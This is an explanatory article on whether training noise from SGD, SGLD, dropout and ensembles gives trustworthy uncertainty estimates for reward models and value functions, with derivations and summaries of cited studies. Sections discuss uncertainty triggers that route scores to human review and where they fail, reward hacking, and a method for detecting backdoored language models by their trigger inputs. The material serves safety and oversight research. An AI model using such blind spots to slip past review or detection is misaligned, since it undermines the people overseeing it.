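# Can training noise give trustworthy uncertainty about a model's learned values?

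## Reward models, value functions and what it means to be unsure of them

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an output is. It learns from judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which outputs are better. Developers use reward models mainly to shape language models. The score can rank candidate answers or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (the model that chooses the outputs) to get as much reward as possible. A value function is a related network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Both learn from limited data, and both ordinarily output a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

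Each training run for these networks starts from partly random weights and uses its examples in random order, so two runs produce slightly different networks, which give quite different scores on some inputs. Several methods use this training noise to measure uncertainty, treating a score as doubtful when the noise changes it a lot. Whether that measure can be trusted is an empirical question. It matters most when the measure controls a trigger, a rule that hands a decision to a person or a stronger judge once uncertainty passes a threshold.

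*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives two real examples of the choice between accepting a reward model's score and asking a person. The researchers trained several copies of a reward model on the same human judgements of how helpful an assistant's replies are. In the first example, a language model's reply wandered off topic, yet one copy gave it a positive score, which means better than average on the paper's normalised scale. Anyone who saw only that score would have accepted a bad answer. The other copies did not all make the same mistake, so combining their scores reduced the error, and a trigger based on disagreement could have sent the reply to a person. In the second example, the reply was long-winded and did not answer the user, but every copy scored it positively, so a trigger based on disagreement would not have fired.

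### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, so most reward models learn from pairs. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that a judge prefers item A to item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then writes each strength as e raised to a score r, which gives

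P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of the answer and returns one number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

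loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. If the chosen answer leads by two points the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. On a pair that the network already ranks correctly, though, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Nothing in the formula alone stops the gaps from growing too large, and that is one route to overconfidence. Developers commonly train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

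This model gives probabilities only for comparisons. A single score of 4.2 has no probabilistic meaning, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step before using a reward score to route or block requests.

### Forecasting the reward

A reward model judges a finished answer. A value function starts from a state, which for a language model means the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far, and predicts the reward from there on:

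V(s_t) = E[r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … | s_t],

where γ is a discount on later rewards. In language-model training the reward normally arrives only at the last token and γ is often 1, so the value of a half-written answer is just the score that the finished answer can expect.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the two standard ways to learn this forecast. With a Monte Carlo target, each prediction is trained to match the score that the completed answer received. With a bootstrapped target, it is trained to match the network's own prediction one token later, and the real score is used only at the end. Ordinary reward models are trained on neither target. In Nikulkov's tests, a standard reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the preferred answer 90.3% of the time from the full texts but 52.0% of the time, close to chance, from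 the first half of each. Adding both targets to the loss raised accuracy on the half-texts to 74.3% and left accuracy on the full texts unchanged.

A value function can go wrong in more ways than a reward model. It inherits the errors of the reward it forecasts, and bootstrapping can pass an error at one token back to earlier tokens. An accurate forecast may also become inaccurate when training changes the policy, because the correct value is an expectation over the policy's own continuations.

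### Two kinds of doubt

The textbook account of uncertainty about a network is Bayesian. It begins with a prior, a distribution over possible parameter settings before any data, and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the observed choices. The result is the posterior:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ).

For a reward model, p(data | θ) is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the raters' choices. Each parameter setting θ gives a new answer its own score, and the spread of those scores under the posterior measures how uncertain the score remains given the data. Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that many settings make similar predictions on a finite training set but may still disagree on new inputs. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with billions of parameters. Training noise is a substitute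 that takes little compute, but there is no general guarantee that its spread is the right size or appears on the right inputs.

The spread across parameter settings is epistemic uncertainty, doubt due to limited data, which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, as when raters split over two decent answers. For the outcome Y of a comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods, separates them with a standard identity:

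Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose every copy of a reward model gives answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B. The total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose half the copies give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%. The average is still 50% and the total variance 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic. More labels would help in the second case but do almost nothing in the first, where a human reviewer would only add one more vote to an even split. A trigger based only on the average probability cannot distinguish the two cases.

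Researchers disagree about how to model the raters' randomness. The plain Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one fixed true reward and that all the label noise comes from the act of choosing, so uncertainty about the reward itself is purely epistemic, as *RewardUQ* notes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead treats the network's internal representation of an answer as random, to capture ambiguity in preferences, and the final-layer weights as random, to capture uncertainty about the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among several value networks and aleatoric uncertainty as the variation among several human annotations of the same action. It then assumes that a function of these uncertainties bounds the size of the reward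 error.

Any scheme of this kind depends mainly on that assumption, and the long-winded reply that every copy scored highly is a counterexample to it, at least where disagreement is the only measure. Some errors fit neither category. If raters consistently favour longer answers whatever their content, more labels from the same raters will narrow the posterior around the wrong reward.

### Calibration

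A scorer is calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it gives an answer probability p of winning, that answer wins a fraction p of the time.

Two scorers can be equally accurate when only one is calibrated. Suppose both judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and each picks the answer that raters prefer in 70 of them. The first assigns a probability of 70% to every pick, so it is calibrated. The second assigns 95%, which implies 5 mistakes rather than the 30 it makes, so it is overconfident. In Bradley-Terry terms, their score gaps are 0.85 and 2.94 points, and dividing the second scorer's gaps by about 3.5 would correct its overconfidence without changing any rankings. Calibration matters when the stated probability determines which pairs a person reviews. If the person reviews every pair below 90%, they will check all 100 of the first scorer's picks but none of the second's, and will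 miss its 30 mistakes.

*RewardUQ* defines calibration for intervals in a similar way. It counts a lower bound as calibrated if the true frequency is no lower than the bound, and an upper bound if the frequency is no higher. Very wide intervals pass this test easily. A scorer that gives 50% to every pair is also perfectly calibrated if the answers come in random order, but it is useless. Besides calibration, a trigger needs uncertainty to be higher on the cases that turn out wrong. Calibration also depends on the set of cases, so a reward model that is calibrated on the pairs its raters saw may be badly miscalibrated on the answers a policy produces after training to score highly on it.

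### The free constant

Preference data leave one thing about a reward completely open. Add a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and each difference between two answers to that prompt stays the same:

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley-Terry probabilities and the loss stay the same too, whatever C(x) is, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. For training a policy this does no harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards which differ only in this way lead to the same optimal policy under the usual objective. For measuring uncertainty it can be serious, because two copies of a reward model may settle on different constants:

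| | Score of A | Score of B | P(A preferred to B) | Score of A after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | +0.5 |
| Copy 2 | 7 | 6 | 73% | +0.5 |

The copies agree on everything the data can determine, yet their scores for A differ by five points. Building intervals from such scores makes the problem worse. *RewardUQ* describes the common method, which takes the mean score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, then compares the highest plausible score of one answer with the lowest plausible score of the other. With a multiple of one, this method puts the probability that A beats B anywhere between 0.2% and 99.97%, although both copies give exactly 73%. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive the general result that expected disagreement is the sum of a term for the judges' differing offsets on the prompt and a term for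 their differing errors on particular answers. Putting each judge on a common scale across the whole dataset does not remove the offsets, because they vary by prompt.

The usual remedy is to centre the rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Gleave and Irving instead measure the variance of the copies' preference probabilities, which the constant doesn't affect. Reports of large disagreement between reward models mean little unless the researchers took one of these precautions or an equivalent one.

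Centring can make selection worse when answers are compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, selected the top-scoring 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers before selection made the selected answers less helpful for all six reward models in the main comparison, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good answers, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not require it. It therefore seems sensible to centre when measuring disagreement, but to check whether centring helps before using it to compare answers across prompts. Thresholds on raw scores are also unreliable. A cut-off that kept 30% of answers on one half of the prompts kept 46 to 60% on a related dataset for five of the six models.

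### Two senses of "learned values"

The phrase "a model's learned values" can mean two things. The first is the contents of a reward model or value function, a mapping from answers or states to numbers that anyone can query and compare with human judgements. Nearly all the evidence about training noise concerns values in this sense. The second is the aims that a policy itself has acquired, which show in what it pursues in situations its training did not cover, but which no part of the policy outputs directly.

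*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a policy implies a reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability an earlier reference model gave it. *RewardUQ* tests a method that switches off random units in such a policy and treats the spread of the implied rewards as uncertainty. This comes closer to the policy's own aims than a separate reward model does. But every policy is, by construction, optimal for the reward it implies, so the implied reward restates how training changed the probabilities of answers and does not identify an aim behind the change.

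A good estimate of a reward model's uncertainty would not establish what values the policy has learned. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies become closely tuned to the particular reward model used to train them, which can include its mistakes. The reward model's uncertainty also doesn't transfer to the policy automatically, because a policy trained on the average score from several copies of the reward model gets no information about how much they disagreed.

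### Where the noise comes from

The methods differ in which random part of training they use.

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, updates the weights from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the weights keep jittering.
- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to those updates, scaled so that the weights should sample the posterior.
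- Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout does the same at prediction time and reads the spread of the outputs as uncertainty.
- Weights saved at different points of one run also differ, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages them, while its extension SWAG fits a Gaussian to them and samples from it.
- Different finetuning seeds change the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the preference data.
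- Different pretraining seeds change the underlying language model, both its initial weights and the sample of text it learns from.
- Bootstrap sampling gives each copy its own version of the data; Gleave and Irving did this by giving every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random.

The spread of scores across reward models reveals less when randomness affects only part of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one language model and differ only in their final scoring layers, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The models gave different scores to the same prompt and answer, so randomness in the final layers is enough to change the scores. But all ten score answers from the same internal features, so if those features don't capture a flaw in an answer, none of the models can detect it.

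## Minibatch noise and Langevin noise as samplers

SGD's minibatch noise is the easiest of these sources of noise to obtain, because every training run produces it. Once the loss has stopped falling, a developer could keep training with a fixed step size, save the weights periodically and treat the saved copies as samples from the posterior. In a simple case, the spread of these samples depends on the step size and batch size, which developers choose for speed and stability, but not on the amount of data.

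### The width of the cloud

Take a model with one parameter θ, measured from the value that minimises the loss. Close to a smooth minimum the average loss per example is roughly a parabola, ½aθ², where a is the curvature, and its gradient is aθ. SGD estimates this gradient from a batch of B examples. If the gradient varies between examples with variance c (the gradient noise), the estimate has a random error with variance c/B. With step size ε, one update is

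θ_new = θ − ε(aθ + error) = (1 − εa)θ − ε × error.

The first term pulls θ towards the minimum and the second knocks it away at random. The cloud settles when the two effects balance, so that the variance V is the same after a step as before it:

V = (1 − εa)²V + ε²c/B.

Multiplying out and dropping ε²a²V, which is tiny for small steps, leaves 2εaV = ε²c/B. Hence

V(SGD) = εc / (2Ba).

The posterior multiplies together the probabilities of all N examples, which adds up their losses. With a flat prior it is proportional to exp(−½Naθ²), a Gaussian with variance

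V(posterior) = 1 / (Na).

The SGD variance and the posterior variance are both smaller where the curvature is greater, which is the reason for hoping that one can stand in for the other. But the SGD variance is εcN/(2B) times the posterior variance, and doubling the data halves the posterior variance without changing the SGD variance.

Suppose θ is the score gap between two styles of answer, and that in 60,000 comparisons raters chose each style half the time. Each comparison contributes a gradient of plus or minus 0.5 to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the gradient noise is 0.25, and the curvature is also 0.25. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.0082 points. The SGD cloud can be wider or narrower than that:

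| Batch size | Step size | Standard deviation of the SGD cloud | Multiple of the posterior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.0028 | 0.34 |

All three runs use the same data and settle around the same minimum, but the spread in the first is ten times the spread in the last. A fixed threshold on the spread could therefore flag a case for human review in one run and not in another, even though the evidence is the same.

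### Tuning SGD to match the posterior

If the settings fix the width, a developer can choose settings that make the width right. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the constant step size that brings the SGD cloud as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

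ε* = (2B/N) × D / Tr(C).

D is the number of parameters, and Tr(C) is the sum of their gradient noises. In the example above, ε* is about 0.0085, a twelfth of the first run's step size.

The result assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, which is plausible when a batch averages many examples, and that its variance is constant throughout the region where the weights move. It also assumes that the steps are small enough for a continuous process to approximate them, and that the loss is quadratic in that region, with positive curvature in every direction. The last assumption is doubtful for neural networks, whose weights can usually move in some directions without changing the loss.

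Momentum, which most training runs use, also changes the width. It carries part of each update over to the next. Mandt and colleagues show that this multiplies the variance by 1/μ, where μ is the fraction of the previous update that SGD discards. The common setting keeps 90% of the previous update, so μ is 0.1, the variance grows tenfold, and the width grows by a factor of about 3.2. With momentum at this setting, the first run in the table would be nearly 11 times too wide instead of 3.4.

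A single step size can correct the overall width of the cloud but not its shape. If the reward model also has a weight on a feature that differs between the two answers in only one comparison out of a hundred, the curvature and gradient noise for that weight both fall to 0.0025. The data constrain this weight far less, so its posterior standard deviation is ten times larger, at 0.082. But the SGD cloud has the same width as before, 0.028, because c/a has not changed. It is 3.4 times too wide for the common feature and about a third of the right width for the rare one. Mandt and colleagues show that with plenty of data and a correct model, the gradient noise matches the curvature in every direction, so SGD produces a round cloud whatever the shape of the posterior. This is a problem for a trigger because it understates doubt about the features that raters had few chances to judge.

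In theory, the remedy is a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each direction its own step size. SGD with the ideal matrix samples the exact posterior under the same assumptions. Mandt and colleagues tested this on linear and logistic regressions with between 3 and 11 features. On data about protein structure, SGD with the best single step size had a KL divergence of 1,001 from the posterior. Adjusting each parameter's step separately reduced this only to 678, while the full matrix reduced it to 1.8. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a scoring layer with 4,096 weights needs about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but a network with 8 billion weights needs 64 billion billion.

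*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still relies on the simpler picture. It treats SGD as a sampler from a tempered posterior, a flatter or sharper version of the true posterior, with a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. The derivation requires gradient noise of equal size in all directions, a condition that fails by a factor of 100 for the two features above. If it held, the cloud would have the right proportions and only its overall scale would need correcting.

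Real training also seldom reaches the settled state that the formulas describe. A weight's starting value loses most of its influence after roughly 1/(εa) steps. At a step size of 0.1, that is 40 steps for the common feature and 4,000 for the rare one. A single pass through 60,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 938 steps, which is too few for the rare feature. Developers also usually shrink the step size towards zero as training ends, which makes the cloud collapse onto the minimum even when there is little data. The jitter in an ordinary reward-model run therefore reflects the training schedule at least as much as the evidence.

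### Adding noise on purpose

SGLD, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, tries to make the width independent of the settings by adding noise of known size. Write U(θ) for the negative logarithm of the posterior, which sums the losses of all N examples and adds a term for the prior. The update is

θ_new = θ − δ × (estimated gradient of U) + √(2δ) × z,

where δ is the step size, z is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for each parameter, and the gradient estimate comes from a batch and is scaled up by N/B. With the exact gradient and very small steps, this process would visit each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

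In one dimension, batch noise adds a variance of δ²N²c/B per step, while the deliberate noise adds 2δ. The batch variance shrinks with the square of δ and the deliberate variance only in proportion to δ, so the deliberate noise dominates when the steps are small enough. The guarantee for SGLD relies on this. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* that SGLD gives exact posterior averages in the long run if the step sizes fall to zero, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets the weights travel as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares limits the total error from batch noise.

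SGLD can converge very slowly. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, cite a best convergence rate of n^(−1/3) for n steps, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps. Mensch and colleagues ran SGLD for 10,000 steps on a linear regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 examples, a problem whose posterior has an exact formula. Their step sizes shrank on a schedule that meets the conditions above. With an initial step size of 0.001, the KL divergence from the true posterior was 19.9 with batches of 8 and 0.84 with batches of 64. With an initial step size of 0.0001, it was 0.48 with batches of 8 and 0.063 with batches of 64, and the latter is close to the 0.055 that sampling error alone would produce. So even where the guarantee applies, the estimated posterior after 10,000 steps can depend heavily on the initial step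 size and batch size.

### Why constant-step SGLD behaves like SGD

Most applications of SGLD hold the step size constant, typically at η/N for some fixed η. Substituting δ = η/N into the update turns it into ordinary SGD with step size η plus a small amount of Gaussian noise. Repeating the balance calculation gives

V(SGLD) = 1/(Na) + ηc/(2Ba).

The first term is the posterior variance and the second is the variance of plain SGD. In the running example, with η = 0.1 and batches of 64, the total is 12.7 times the posterior variance, so the cloud is about 3.6 times as wide as the posterior. The deliberate noise supplies 8% of the variance. With ten times as much data and the same η, the cloud would be 10.9 times as wide as the posterior, because the posterior would narrow while the SGD term stayed the same.

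Brosse and colleagues prove the general version for smooth losses with a single minimum and curvature bounded away from zero. They compare SGLD and SGD runs that start from the same weights and draw the same batches, so only the deliberate noise can separate them. At each step, this noise adds 2δ per parameter to the expected squared distance between the runs, while the curvature of the loss pulls them back together. The expected squared distance never exceeds 2D/m, where m is the smallest curvature of the summed loss. Since m grows in proportion to N, the two clouds become indistinguishable as the dataset grows. In a one-dimensional linear regression, they also prove that the distance between the SGLD cloud and the posterior does not shrink to zero.

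Their simulations of logistic regression, with 100 to 100,000 examples, agree. The distance between the average sample and the posterior's peak fell in proportion to 1/N for Langevin sampling with exact gradients, but levelled off for SGLD and SGD.

The resemblance to SGD is not equally strong in every direction, though, and the difference matters for rare features:

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
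|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0082 | 0.082 |
| SGD, step 0.1, batch 64 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| SGLD with the same settings | 0.029 | 0.086 |

SGLD's spread is far too wide for the common feature but only 6% too wide for the rare one, where SGD's was much too narrow. Under these assumptions SGLD always overstates uncertainty, which is safer for a trigger than understating it but leads to unnecessary reviews. It also distorts comparisons between weights, because the rare weight should be ten times as uncertain as the common one and SGLD makes it only three times as uncertain. The regression tests of Mandt and colleagues partly fit this pattern. On the protein data, SGLD had a KL divergence of 4.5, far better than the 1,001 for SGD with a single step size, but on a dataset for recognising skin in images it did worse than SGD, at 0.91 against 0.47.

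Brosse and colleagues also analyse a fix that uses a control variate. The method finds a reference point θ* close to the minimum, then subtracts each batch example's gradient at θ* from its gradient at the current weights. Near the minimum the two gradients are almost equal, so most of the batch noise cancels. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance from θ*, and the cloud of sampled weights approaches the posterior as N grows.

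Finding θ* accurately enough takes an initial computation proportional to the dataset size N. After that, the number of operations needed for a sample of given relative accuracy does not grow with N, whereas Langevin sampling with exact gradients must process every example at every step. Each update needs either a second gradient calculation for every example in the batch or a stored gradient for every example in the dataset, and storing them is infeasible for a large network. The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys. That condition can hold when training changes only a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, but not when it changes the language model as well.

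An alternative is to take smaller steps. In the example, η would have to be about 0.00085 to bring the SGD term down to a tenth of the posterior variance for the common feature. The common weight would then lose most of its correlation with its earlier position after about 4,700 steps, or five passes through the data. The rare weight would take 500 passes. Mandt and colleagues argue that under favourable assumptions no general method based on batch gradients can produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass, so some of this computation is unavoidable.

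### Heavy-tailed noise and Adam

All of these formulas describe gradient noise by its variance. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors occur far more often than a Gaussian would allow, the variance may be infinite, which would make the formulas meaningless. Mensch and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Simsekli and others that the minibatch noise of SGD closely resembles such a distribution. Mensch and colleagues added artificial heavy-tailed noise to exact gradients in a one-dimensional problem with several peaks. SGLD quickly failed as they increased the scale of the noise, because a single huge gradient can move the weights very far. Two versions that limit how far one gradient can move the weights remained stable. One clips the gradient step. The other, their own method, moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to set the probability of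 each direction.

The experiment shows what heavy tails would do to SGLD, but not how heavy the tails are when a reward model trains. Mensch and colleagues come closest to that setting. They trained a small classifier on frozen features from a 350-million-parameter OPT language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a task with nearly the same mathematical form as choosing between two answers. With 25,000 training reviews and small batches, SGLD lost accuracy and assigned lower probabilities to the correct labels, while their method stayed stable. With larger batches, SGLD's accuracy recovered, but at moderate batch sizes its probabilities remained worse.

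Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Mandt and colleagues show that when each parameter has its own step size, the best one is inversely proportional to the parameter's gradient variance. Adam and similar optimisers divide by the square root of that variance, so they only partly correct the shape of the cloud. In a rough calculation for the two features, which assumes that noise dominates the gradients near the minimum, Adam's cloud is about 3.2 times as wide for the rare weight as for the common one. The ratio is 10 for the posterior and 1 for SGD. The overall width of Adam's cloud would still depend on the step size and the batch size.

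### Comparison with a reference sampler

Researchers can compute the posterior for regression problems. For neural networks, the best available reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior. HMC uses the gradient over the full dataset at every step and rejects some moves to correct for numerical error. In the limit of infinite time, it samples the true posterior.

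Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using about 41,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each sample took about 70,000 passes through the data, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training epochs. They compared the result with methods that need less computation. In the table, total variation is the average difference between a method's class probabilities and HMC's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others.

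| Method | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One network trained with SGD | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Measured by total variation, SGLD closed about 70% of the gap between a single network's agreement with HMC and the agreement of HMC runs with each other. That is much better than the theory of constant step sizes might suggest, but this SGLD run lasted 10,000 epochs, and reward models commonly train for one. An ensemble of independently trained networks came about as close, although it is not meant to be a sampler.

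The single network was very overconfident. SGLD tended to be underconfident, and its confidence was slightly lower than HMC's. The one-parameter theory predicts an error in this direction, although a deep network violates its assumptions. Of the methods that Izmailov and colleagues tested, ensembles and a method that fits a simple Gaussian to the posterior were the best calibrated, better than HMC. A method can match the posterior closely and still be poorly calibrated, because the posterior depends on the prior and the model, and either can be wrong.

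The last column of the table shows that on photographs the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted, HMC was about eight points less accurate than SGLD and no better than the single network. Better sampling of the posterior made predictions worse once the inputs differed from the training data. A reward model faces a similar shift, because a policy trained against it produces answers that differ from the reward model's training data. HMC was also mediocre at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen picture of a house number, a kind of image absent from training, got lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar image. The figure was 88% for HMC, 85% for an ensemble, and 99% for a specialised detector that examines the network's internal features.

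HMC is an imperfect reference. A standard test found that separate runs agreed well for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not converged to a common distribution. Later researchers have still used these runs as a reference. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), using a network from the HMC study, found that ensembles whose members also use dropout or similar noise approximated the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in several settings. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the HMC study as the largest of its kind.

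### SGLD on language models

The guarantee behind SGLD probably fails altogether for large networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) notes that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows as the weights move away from a minimum. Even deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, exceed that limit when they have more than one layer, and earlier mathematical results show that Langevin updates can then diverge. The paper recommends checking whether a sampler correctly explores the neighbourhood of one trained solution, rather than trying to sample the whole posterior.

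They test this by estimating how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss tightens, a rate that can be calculated exactly for deep linear networks. In these networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, plain SGLD estimated the rate correctly on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. Versions that rescale each parameter's step, as Adam and RMSProp do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

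Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried the samplers on a four-layer transformer trained on text. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning. A user who wants a single uncertainty figure for a reward score could not tell from the figure that SGLD had failed in this way.

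Work on larger models has mostly served another purpose, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran SGLD around the trained weights of Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and recorded the loss on many pieces of text at each sampled setting of the weights. If the losses on two texts rise and fall together, the model depends on the same weights for both, which suggests that training on one would affect the other. The method linked words with their translations and numerals with their spelled-out forms. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) repeats the sampling at successive checkpoints of a training run to track how such links change.

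Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used the same technique to flag anomalous inputs. They start with a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally. They then measure how strongly a new input's loss correlates with the losses on the trusted set as SGLD perturbs the weights, and treat a weak correlation as suspicious. They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger phrase or pattern. For every type of backdoor tested, the method ranked an input containing the trigger as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time.

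This comes closer to a useful trigger than any other SGLD result for language models, and it uses correlation instead of the raw spread. Abnormal inputs tended to show a larger spread in loss, but Keenan and colleagues chose correlation because those large variances could otherwise dominate the score. Correlations also barely change if a wrong step size makes the whole cloud of samples three times too wide, whereas an interval around a reward score becomes three times too wide. Success at attribution or anomaly detection is therefore weak evidence that the spread is calibrated.

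A reward model's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a backdoor. Every copy of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward model scored the long-winded reply highly, and this may have come from the same preference for length that raises the scores of many good answers. If so, the reply's score would move together with the scores of trusted answers and would not set off the alarm.

### What sampling around one solution measures

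To keep SGLD near the trained weights w*, these methods replace the prior with a pull towards w*. The sampler's target becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−β × summed loss − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where β is an inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull. In one dimension the target's variance is 1/(βNa + γ). Someone has to choose both β and γ, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous understanding of how to do so, although their attribution results were stable across a wide range of settings.

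The choice of γ can determine the uncertainty estimate. With β = 1 and γ = 100, the standard deviation of the common weight in the running example is 0.0081, almost exactly the posterior's, but that of the rare weight is 0.063, compared with 0.082 under the posterior. Raising γ to 10,000 reduces the rare weight's standard deviation to 0.0099, about an eighth of the posterior's. In a direction that the data do not constrain at all, the variance is 1/γ.

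Reward models always have at least one such direction, the free constant in their scores. If the scoring layer has an adjustable constant term, plain SGD never moves it, because its gradient is always zero. SGLD does move it, because SGLD adds noise to every parameter. Only γ holds the constant in place, so variation in the constant can account for most of the spread in raw scores. SGLD samples therefore need centring as much as separately trained copies do.

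Even with well-chosen settings, local sampling measures only how much the scores can change when the weights move a short way from one solution and still fit the raters' choices almost as well. This is part of epistemic uncertainty, and it can reveal scores that depend on poorly determined weights. It leaves out other solutions that fit the choices equally well, which a different training run might have found. It is less clear what local sampling measures for a value function with bootstrapped targets, because the loss changes while the sampler runs.

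The omitted part appears to be the larger one, at least for ordinary prediction. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compared plain ensembles with ensembles that add a local posterior approximation around each member. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones generally did as well or better on data like the training data. None of these experiments measured the calibration of a reward model's scores, so the case for using SGLD on reward models rests on an analogy with classifiers. The classifier results show little advantage for SGLD over training several networks.

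## Dropout at prediction time

SGLD needs a long sampling run after training has finished. Dropout avoids this. Developers already use it in training to limit overfitting, because it stops a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. MC dropout has three steps:

1. During training, set each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability p, using a fresh random pattern (a mask) for every example. Divide the surviving units by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same.
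2. After training, run the same input through the network T times, with a new mask each time.
3. Take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

If five passes score an answer at 1.8, 2.3, 1.1, 2.4 and 1.9, the reward estimate is 1.9 and the uncertainty is about 0.5. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

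### The Bayesian argument

The argument relies on variational inference, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a family of simpler distributions. If q is a member of the family, the best q has the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, which is the same as minimising

−E_q[log p(data | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term falls as q fits the data better, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior.

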